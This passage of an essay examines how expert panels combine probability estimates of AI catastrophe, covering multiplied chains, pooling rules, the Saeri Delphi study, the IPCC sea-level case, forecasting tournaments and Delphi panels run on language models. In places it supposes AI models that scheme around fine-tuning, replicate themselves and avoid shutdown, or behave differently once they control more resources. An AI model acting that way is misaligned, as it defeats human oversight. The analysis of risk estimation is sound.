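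*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a long list of alternatives can cause the opposite error. If a system could cause harm in ten independent ways, and each is given a cautious-sounding 10% probability, the total probability of harm is 65%. If the true figure for each were 2%, the total would be 18%.

Defenders of multiplication point out that some events do require many things to happen. Yudkowsky had criticized, among others, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether freezing the dead could work. Kaufman replied that each probability in the estimate already took the earlier steps into account. Kaufman had left out alternative routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest, and wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Carlsmith thought that forecasting the conclusion directly could obscure how many things have to go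 wrong. An expert who gives a total without working through the steps may only be repeating the opinion of friends and colleagues. Carlsmith suspected that this social influence affected the report's estimates too.

The dispute was still unsettled when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The review gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut them down, and an 80% chance that the agents can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and answered that each figure assumed the earlier failures. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that saying so doesn't ensure that the numbers are right. He imagines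 someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year of a century, because 99% sounds safe for any one year. Over the century, that implies a 63% chance of disaster.

Two of the nine reviewers thought the products of their own premise probabilities were too low. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but the stated total was 65%. In the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo attributed the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised by a product of 0.4% and would have guessed "closer to a couple percent". Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased the figure downwards, even if the argument needed them all. The other seven stated totals nearly match the products, so there are few independent direct estimates to compare. Using Kokotajlo's stated total instead of the product would raise the panel's mean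 from 11.2% to 13.6% and leave the median at 3.5%.

A direct estimate may be higher than the product of the premise probabilities because it includes routes to catastrophe that the premises omit, so the difference doesn't prove that the product is wrong. Carlsmith regarded the 5% as a lower bound for this reason and would have added a percentage point or two. Lifland gave 30% for the six-premise argument and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A panel that wants to test for the fallacy therefore has to ask for the probability that every listed premise is true, as Good Judgment did, and keep other routes separate.

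### How a panel could choose between the totals

The two experts at the start of this section could find out which of their totals to use by asking why they disagree. Perhaps expert 1 thinks the company's engineers are excellent and expert 2 thinks they are careless. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith recommends making such a shared cause its own premise. If there is a 50% chance that the engineers are excellent, and each layer has a 90% chance of working if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't, the total is 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 1% = 41%. The panel can then investigate the engineers' record, and would learn much more from that than from averaging again.

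If the experts disagree about the safeguards because of one test and about the monitoring because of an unrelated one, the panel should average the probabilities for each premise before calculating the total. The same applies when different members are experts on different premises. Someone who knows how fast AI is advancing may know little about how governments respond to disasters. Most panels will have both kinds of disagreement, so the best total may lie between the two calculations. Pivato likewise concludes that a panel can't build a sound group estimate from its members' probabilities alone.

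Each member should also multiply the probabilities they gave the premises and compare the product with their direct estimate. If the two differ, as Kokotajlo's did, the member can identify the premise responsible, or a route to the outcome that the chain omits, and revise one of the figures. Members should do this before the panel combines their judgments, because afterwards nobody can tell whether a gap comes from the members' reasoning or from the pooling rule.

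Testing could show which method is more accurate for short chains of events. Reviewers could predict whether testers will get past a system's safeguards next month, whether monitoring will then miss the attack, and whether the company will then take more than a day to respond. They would give a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps happened, and a separate probability for the whole chain. If the two ways of combining their answers by medians gave 3.5% and 9.6%, as they did for Carlsmith's reviewers, they would predict about 7 and 19 completed chains out of 200. That difference would be easy to detect if the chains came from many separate systems.

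The same data would test Yudkowsky's explanation. If it is right, the later steps in a chain should happen more often than the reviewers estimated when the first step unexpectedly comes true. If they don't, the reviewers were updating enough, and panels could put more trust in multiplied estimates, at least for short chains.

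## Whether averaging and ranking hide minority warnings and tail risks

Suppose ten experts estimate the risk that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, and a regulator allows deployment only if the panel's combined estimate is at most 1%. Nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%.

| Rule | Combined risk | Estimate the tenth expert must exceed to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | None is high enough |
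| Mean without the highest and lowest estimates | 0.1% | None is high enough |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | About 99.99999% |
| Mean | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| Highest estimate | 20% | 1% |

Of the pooling rules, only the ordinary mean stops deployment. Even if three more experts joined the dissenter at 20%, the median would still be 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives the dissenter some influence, but it would exceed 1% only if the dissenter were almost certain of a catastrophe. The ordinary mean depends on whom the regulator invites, and adding 13 more experts at 0.1% would lower it to 0.97%.

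Even when the mean stops deployment, it leaves out the dissenter's reason. Perhaps the dissenter thinks that the company ended its tests after a few hours and that the model could carry out a serious attack if it ran for several days. A longer test would show whether that is true, but a regulator who receives only the 2.1% mean doesn't know there is a reason to run one. The mean would have been the same if all ten experts had said 2.1% and none had a specific worry to investigate. In the actual panel, the dissenter's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean, and publishing that share would at least show readers that one person's argument decided the result.

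### How severity scores rank a million deaths below 99

Rankings can hide a tail risk, an improbable outcome that would do very great harm, even when no expert disagrees about it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the severity of AI risks on a scale from 1 (minor injuries at most) through 3 (1 to 99 casualties) to 5 (more than a million deaths).

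A risk with an 80% chance of harm at level 1 and a 20% chance of harm at level 5 (more than a million deaths) has an average severity of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. A second risk that is certain to cause harm at level 3 (at most 99 casualties) scores 3 and ranks higher, even though the first has an expected toll of more than 200,000 deaths. The first risk would need a 50% chance of level 5 harm to tie with the second.

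In financial terms, level 1 covers losses below $10,000, level 2 losses up to $1 million, level 3 up to $100 million and level 4 up to $10 billion. Each limit is a hundred times the one before, so averaging the levels is roughly like averaging the logarithms of the losses. This reduces the influence of the largest losses, much as the geometric mean of odds reduced the influence of the expert who said 20%.

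*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with ratings of this kind. An ordinal scale orders its levels but doesn't fix the distances between them, so arithmetic on the level numbers can mislead. One problem is risk inversion, in which the larger of two risks gets the lower rating, as in the example. Another is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. For instance, level 4 in the AI study covers mass casualties of any size up to a million deaths.

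Krisper wants to replace such ratings with fully quantitative estimates. That would be hard for a panel that has to compare deaths with the collapse of a democracy, which have no common unit. But a panel can keep the five levels and still avoid the inversion if it ranks risks by their probability of level 5, separately from their average score.

### What the 272-expert study averaged

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, participants saw anonymous comments and histograms of one another's answers. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated the severity of only those they knew about. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

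For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, covering the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. This is better than asking for a single rating, because an expert who expects little harm but fears a disaster can express both. Saeri and colleagues reported means for severity and for the probability of catastrophe, but medians for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

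Without new measures, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest mean severity. The last column is estimated from the confidence intervals and the number of people who claimed expertise in each risk. If some of them skipped the question, the true spread is somewhat smaller.

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Approximate standard deviation among experts |
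|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

Three risks tie with a severity score of 3.49, although their mean probabilities of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. The intervals overlap, so that difference could be due to chance. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is harder to attribute to chance. Their severity scores differ by only 0.05, but experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was much more likely than one from false information.

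The choice of score also affects which risks rank highest. AI misalignment is not among the top five by severity. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic measures lowered its probability of catastrophe by eight percentage points, to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. That is higher than the probability for false information and about the same as that for competitive dynamics. An official who wanted to prevent the worst outcomes but looked only at the five most severe risks would have overlooked misalignment.

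The standard deviations are larger than the means, which suggests that most experts gave fairly low probabilities and a minority gave very high ones. For dangerous capabilities, a panel in which three quarters of the experts said 6% and the rest said 67% would have about the same mean and standard deviation. Its median would be 6%. Many other patterns would also fit, but they all involve a great deal of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues write that experts diverged "sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, and that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails.

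The confidence intervals don't show this disagreement, because they measure how precisely the study estimated the mean. With enough participants, the interval around 21.5% could be very narrow even if every expert said either 6% or 67%. The interactive charts in MIT's *Severity & Concern* show average scores and the share of responses at each severity level. Saeri and colleagues have also published their data, so readers can calculate the medians. If the medians for many of the 18 risks are below 10%, the main finding depends on a worried minority, and readers should know what that minority is worried about.

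The study did collect reasons, and participants could read one another's comments in full. A sample summary of the comments on misalignment includes points that only one expert made. But for the published excerpts, Saeri and colleagues chose three to five comments for each risk, and their first criterion was that a comment should reflect a pattern across several experts. Even a good warning from only one expert would not meet that criterion.

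Their rule for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility also allows some dissent, because it requires at least 90% of the ratings, not all of them, to be within one point of the median. On a panel of 120, the result could still count as consensus if twelve experts rated a group "not at all vulnerable" while most of the others rated it "extremely vulnerable".

### Top concerns, joint risks and forecasting tournaments

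Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Different groups of experts contributed to the two rankings, since people could name risks outside their expertise, and publicity may have influenced those choices. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

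Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was a top concern for only 27% of the experts. Lists of this kind omit each person's fourth choice, so a risk that all 272 experts considered the fourth most worrying would get no votes and finish last.

None of these rankings gives the probability of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for it, and they warn readers not to infer it from the separate figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the risks overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes would all happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one could be as low as the largest single figure, about 21.5%. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety overall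 would want to know this combined probability, and one more survey question could provide an estimate.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, and attribute the gap partly to definitions. In the tournament they use as an example, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, while their own study required only a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than expert forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

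The choice of average probably widens the gap between forecasters and AI specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means. In the ten-expert example, the mean is 21 times the median of the same answers. Nobody can tell how much the two groups disagree until they use the same definition and each publish a mean and a median.

Because the definition is broad, the means can also combine estimates about different kinds of harm. One expert might put 20% on level 5 because of a possible pandemic and another because of cybercrime losses. Their average would be 20%, but the two would want different precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

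### Ice sheets and the 2007 sea-level range

A panel that writes an agreed text can lose a tail risk by leaving it out of the number most people will quote. The best-known case is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise by the 2090s. In a table for policymakers, the IPCC gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres across six emissions scenarios, and noted in the heading that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, and scientists had recently seen glaciers speed up after an ice shelf collapsed.

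The IPCC (2007) discussed the omission in the text. If faster ice flow grew in proportion to global temperature, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. Larger values were possible, but the IPCC thought the ice was too poorly understood to estimate their likelihood or set an upper limit. The published range for each scenario covered the middle 90% of the spread in climate model results, as the IPCC explained in its more detailed chapter, so it did not include all the uncertainty about sea level.

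In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that policymakers focus on such numbers and overlook the more extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out. The new range was narrower than the one in the IPCC's 2001 report, and its upper limit was lower, although the latest observations had made scientists less sure about the ice. In Peck's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* (2007), Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, said that the parts people disagree about may be the most important, "because that's where the big, big changes could be".

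Solomon and colleagues called several of these criticisms misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, and pointed to the caveats in the text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people often quoted the maximum of 59 centimetres without any caveat. The caveats were accurate, but a town planner looking for a worst-case figure would have found only that maximum in the table.

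For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed participants and studied the IPCC's documents to find out how this happened. New data were the main cause, but new writing teams and a new division into chapters made agreement harder. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. O'Reilly and colleagues thought the IPCC authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but could have published the whole range of estimates and stated that they disagreed. Another IPCC working group did something similar in the same assessment. It gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and described its confidence in that range.

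The same report handled a disagreement about warming similarly. It gave a 66% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 2°C and 4.5°C. Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, wanted to tell policymakers the chance of warming above 4.5°C. Dividing the remaining 34% equally between the two ends would make the chance 17%, but the IPCC had written only that such values "cannot be excluded". One of the scientists who led the work told Socolow that the experts disagreed. Some thought warming above 4.5°C was very unlikely, which Socolow takes to mean about 5%, while others thought it too hard to assign any probability at the upper end.

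Averaging would have hidden less than this compromise did, because even a simple average of 17% and 5% would have shown policymakers that the risk was far from negligible. Socolow recommended that the authors report what probability each camp gave and why.

Some climate scientists think such cases form a pattern. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) call it "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it partly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Hansen (2007) recalls that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, scientists seemed to gain authority by calling the warning alarmist. The ozone layer is a clearer example of a neglected warning that proved right. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how, from 1974, scientists projected ozone depletion with models that nearly always left out certain chemical reactions. Most researchers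 had dismissed these reactions, though some were concerned. The reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which was discovered in 1985.

### The defence of discounting outliers

Dramatic warnings can also be wrong. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard projected in *Nature* that melting Antarctic ice alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. They relied on a theory that tall ice cliffs would collapse once the floating ice in front of them had gone. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025), in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, describe how the study influenced coastal planning before other scientists had tested it. In 2021 DeConto and colleagues lowered the projection to half a metre or less. Later modelling by another team suggested that the cliffs would not collapse in this way before 2100.

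Lipscomb and colleagues want planners to take costly action only on claims that a diverse group of experts judges to be supported by several independent lines of good evidence. Planners would use weaker claims to test their plans against bad outcomes. In their example, engineers design a levee for one metre of sea-level rise, with the option of raising it later to cope with 1.5 metres. A new, poorly supported study then raises the possibility of three metres. If preparing for three metres costs about the same as preparing for 1.5, the engineers might as well change the contingency plan. If it means buying much more land now, they should wait for better evidence.

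A safety panel could treat minority warnings in a similar way, asking for cheap precautions immediately and for expensive ones only after someone has checked the warning. But waiting is safer with the levee than with an AI model, because the sea is rising by only about 3.7 millimetres a year and engineers have time to learn whether the warning is right. A company that releases a dangerous model may not be able to withdraw it before it does serious harm, and if the company has published the model's weights, other people will already have copies.

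Some extreme answers are mistakes. If the dissenter in the ten-expert panel meant 0.2% and typed 20%, correcting the error would lower the mean from 2.1% to 0.11%. Such errors would be a serious problem for a panel that always adopted its highest estimate. If one answer in a hundred is much too high by mistake, a panel of ten would stop about 10% of safe systems for that reason alone, and a panel of 272 would stop more than 93%. Adding experts would therefore make this rule worse, even if the new members were as careful as the rest.

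Giving the most worried member control also makes a panel easy to capture. A competitor would need to influence only one expert to keep a rival's product off the market. The median prevents this, which is a good reason to use it when nobody has time to question the experts.

Most outliers are probably wrong, as defenders of the median can point out, but as with the earlier panel of three, that doesn't justify ignoring them. If the risk is 20% when the flaw reported by the dissenter exists and 0.1% when it doesn't, the overall risk exceeds 1% once the chance that the flaw exists is above about 4.5%.

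If warnings like this one prove right 5% of the time, the overall risk is 1.1% and the system narrowly fails. The company could then run the longer test the dissenter had in mind, which we can assume would detect a real flaw nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the overall risk falls to 0.2%. The regulator could then approve the system without deciding how much weight a lone dissenter deserves. If the test detects the flaw, the other nine experts have good reason to change their minds.

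A panel can reject an outlying number and still investigate the argument behind it. Asking for that argument protects the panel from typing errors, since an expert who mistyped 0.2% will have no argument for the number they entered. It also makes the panel harder to capture, because experts are less likely to give a dishonest estimate if they have to explain it. It works less well for warnings that no practical test can check, such as the claim that a model will behave differently once it controls far more resources than any tester can give it. For those, the regulator has to judge how often similar warnings have been right.

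### How often dissenters prove right

Famous cases can't show how often dissenters turn out to be right, because people remember the scientists who were right about the ozone layer and forget most of those who warned of harms that never happened. Lipscomb and colleagues chose their example because it turned out badly, as did critics of the IPCC. To estimate the rate, a panel needs to record all its dissents before anyone knows which were right.

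The list would need a fixed definition of dissent, such as an estimate at least ten times the panel's median. Each dissenter would write down the flaw they suspected, the test that would reveal it and the result they expected. The panel would record the other members' predictions for the same test and later compare them with the dissenter's. It should also list cases where one expert thinks a system is much safer than the rest do, because panels may be wrong to ignore those dissents too.

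The predictions should be specific enough to check. For example, one participant in the Delphi study expected that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own.

Like the record of votes, the independent tests would have to include rejected systems. If testers examined only the warnings that seemed plausible, dissenters would look more reliable than they are. Testers also should not know how many experts supported each claim, since they may search harder for a flaw that most of the panel expects.

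A fairly short list of checked warnings could be useful. If testers checked 65 warnings like the one in the ten-expert example and none proved right, the regulator could be fairly confident that such warnings are right less than 4.5% of the time, and would have evidence for setting the next one aside. If six or seven proved right, the rate would be about 10%, and a regulator that relied on the median would be approving systems whose real risk was about 2%, twice its limit.

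## Whether repeated rounds make panels more accurate or only more alike

A panel can also show its members one another's answers and ask them again before combining the results. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. In the early version described by IFTF, a futures research group, experts filled in questionnaires anonymously, and the organisers sent them a summary and invited them to reconsider, repeating this four times. The aim was to keep experts from compromising, yielding to strong personalities or deferring to the most senior person, as people often do in meetings. Opinions usually converged but occasionally split into two camps.

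The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The table follows *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues.

| Step | What happens | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess | Copying others, or fixing on a first guess |
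| Discuss | Experts see all the answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true figure high or low | Experts answering different questions, or missing evidence that a colleague has |
| Estimate | Each expert privately answers again | Agreeing in public to keep the peace |
| Aggregate | An analyst averages the second answers and reports them individually too | Hiding the disagreement that remains |

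The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test people's reasoning and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. Hemming and colleagues want the group to discuss outlying answers and remove only those that are clearly wrong, such as a probability above 100%. They also advise organisers to withhold background data until after the first round, because experts may cling to any figure they see.

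### Two reasons for answers to converge

Experts may give more similar answers in a second round because they have learned from one another, or because they saw where the group stood and moved towards it.

Experts who learn from each other can move outside the range of their original estimates, while experts who simply drift towards the average cannot. In an earlier example, two reviewers each put the risk at 10% after separate tests, although someone who knew both results would have said 55%. If the reviewers exchange only their numbers, each sees that the other agrees, and both stay at 10%. They reach 55% only if they exchange the test results.

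Drift toward the group average can still make individual experts look more accurate. Suppose two experts put the probability of an event at 10% and 50%, then each moves halfway to their average of 30%, ending at 20% and 40%.

| | First round: 10% and 50% | Second round: 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average squared error if the event happens | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Experts' average squared error if it doesn't | 0.13 | 0.10 |
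| Error of the mean if the event happens | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Error of the mean if it doesn't | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The experts' average score improves however the event turns out, even though nobody has learned anything about it. The mean of their judgments is exactly as accurate as before. A study that finds individuals did better in the second round therefore hasn't shown that the panel did better.

Drift does change the mean when some people move further than others. In the last section's panel, nine experts said 0.1% and one said 20%. The mean was 2.1%, above the 1% limit, so deployment was stopped. Suppose the dissenter drops to 5% after seeing the answers, and the others rise to 0.2%. The mean is now 0.68%, so the regulator approves the system.

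### Evidence from reefs and student elections

RAND's early experiments suggest that repeated rounds pull people toward both the group's median and the true answer. How far people moved between the first two rounds depended on their distance from each.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known within months. They divided 76 people at random into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Typically, about 67% of a person's changes were improvements, compared with about 52% of the changes in a group's average. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, mostly by small amounts. The groups' ranges, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time,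 did so 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

Drift could explain part of the difference between individuals and groups, but the discussion also corrected some mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey tow, noticed the error and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink, since people typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates. However, the study had no control group, so people might have improved just as much if they had only been asked to think again.

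*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups have also accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. But we can't tell from accurate final answers how much the discussion contributed.

Anonymous rounds don't remove every pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that a panellist's confidence may signal status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Someone who writes "I am certain" can therefore sway other panellists even if they don't know who wrote it.

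Groups can also agree too early because nobody mentions the decisive facts. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which each member has different information and the best choice is clear only to someone who has all of it. In the classic 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read everything, more than four fifths of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers scattered that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did. The groups spent their time on facts that everyone already knew. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything.

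A safety panel could easily have a hidden profile. Suppose three reviewers start with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous. All have read the same reassuring test result, which divides the odds by ten. Each has also heard privately of a different worrying incident, which triples the odds, so each arrives at 7%. If they knew about all three incidents, and the incidents were independent evidence, they would say 40%. A coordinator who saw three identical answers would probably think the panel had finished.

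Most hidden-profile experiments used groups that talked freely, so they don't directly test Delphi. Written rounds might do better, because every member has to give reasons and nobody can dominate the conversation. That advantage disappears if the organisers circulate only averages or drop any reason that just one person gave.

### Two attempts to change minds about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave experts and superforecasters much more time to learn from one another than most panels have. Participants forecast threats including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked alone, then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.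 The median AI expert finished with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in 2050 would do the same. But they also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which is harder to explain by sincere belief.

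One superforecaster who took part complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main disagreements. Superforecasters and experts also both underestimated AI progress, and the discussion did not correct this. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

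In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by about 2030 would change their minds. The figures of 25% and 0.1% that Lohn used to explain Belief and Plausibility come from this study, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

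| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

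The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The groups roughly agreed about the next thousand years, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outthink humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The institute found that they disagreed about when AI would be far ahead of people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

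The search for cruxes suggests that more discussion would not have helped much. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theoretical arguments, so hearing more of those arguments was unlikely to persuade them.

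Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues can be reasonable, but if ten experts are each waiting to see what the other nine do, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgments.

These participants were chosen because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel may converge more. The subject probably matters too. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, argue that expert judgment plausibly deserves special weight only where people understand the local causes well, though they think good elicitation methods can improve it. By that standard, rounds should help a panel more in predicting how a company's monitoring might fail next month than in predicting the fate of humanity by 2100.

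Both studies recorded what people thought before much of the recent progress in AI. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to question them roughly every month. Asking the same people repeatedly can show whether experts change their views as AI changes, which neither earlier study lasted long enough to show.

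### Fifty instances of one model

Language models can complete a Delphi study in minutes. Barrett and colleagues ran 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and assigned them 40 roles, such as a technology futurist and a macroeconomist. They set the randomness high to encourage varied answers. After each round, every instance received the others' answers and a statistical summary. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds at the latest. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the instances that had changed their answers least.

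Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template was to be sustained. The panel gave 19% to the defeater that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% to each of the other seven, one of which was that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. They ran the whole process ten times, and the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points across the runs.

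That spread shows that someone who ran the same model with the same instructions would get a similar answer, though the answer could still be wrong. It doesn't show that 50 independent experts agree. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, before much of the experimental research on scheming, so all 50 instances have the same gap in their knowledge, whatever their role.

The spread is rather large for averages of 50 answers. If the answers in a run were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages would vary by only about 1.4 points from run to run. A variation of 4 points would require a standard deviation of nearly 30. The answers may have varied that much, or the feedback may have shifted the answers within each run in a different direction, or the weights may have let a few instances largely determine the average.

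The weights are questionable in any case, because the rule, taken literally, gives infinite weight to an instance that never changes its answer. Barrett and colleagues regard consistency as a sign of credibility, but a panellist can also be consistent out of stubbornness. In the reef study, the rule would have given less weight to the participant who corrected an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6.

They had first tested the method on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The model panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely. It also tended to be wrong on questions where its answers varied more. That link narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). If spread had nothing to do with error, a difference at least this large would appear about 5%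 of the time. RAND's early experiments with people likewise found larger first-round errors where answers were more dispersed. If spread is a sign of likely error, repeating rounds until the answers agree removes that sign but may not correct the error.

### Five roles and several models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses a smaller panel and tests it more thoroughly. Five instances of a model play experts such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. Each gives an estimate with written reasons. Another instance, acting as mediator, summarises the figures and the main arguments without saying who made them. The experts then answer again.

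The accuracy tests used three cybersecurity benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at tasks such as exploiting software flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's result and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the names of the agents and benchmarks were removed, so they were using what they knew about the agents. The tests are good evidence that models can make such estimates, but they had only one round, so they don't show whether a second round improves the estimates.

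Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared the models with people. One comparison used estimates that Malcolm Murray and colleagues had collected from cybersecurity experts, who judged how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, and the Opus panel differed from the same human panel by 12.8. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the closer match doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was more accurate.

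The models did worse on less familiar questions. Both gave median estimates of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise from ice-sheet melt by 2050 under high warming, while human experts gave 120. In a ransomware study led by Steve Barrett, the Opus panel's estimate was 175 attackers in the most dangerous scenario, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 30 for the human panel.

The ransomware study also allowed Lorenz and Fritz to measure where disagreement came from and how much of it survived the mediator's summary.

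| Panellists who differ only in | Difference in the first round | Difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
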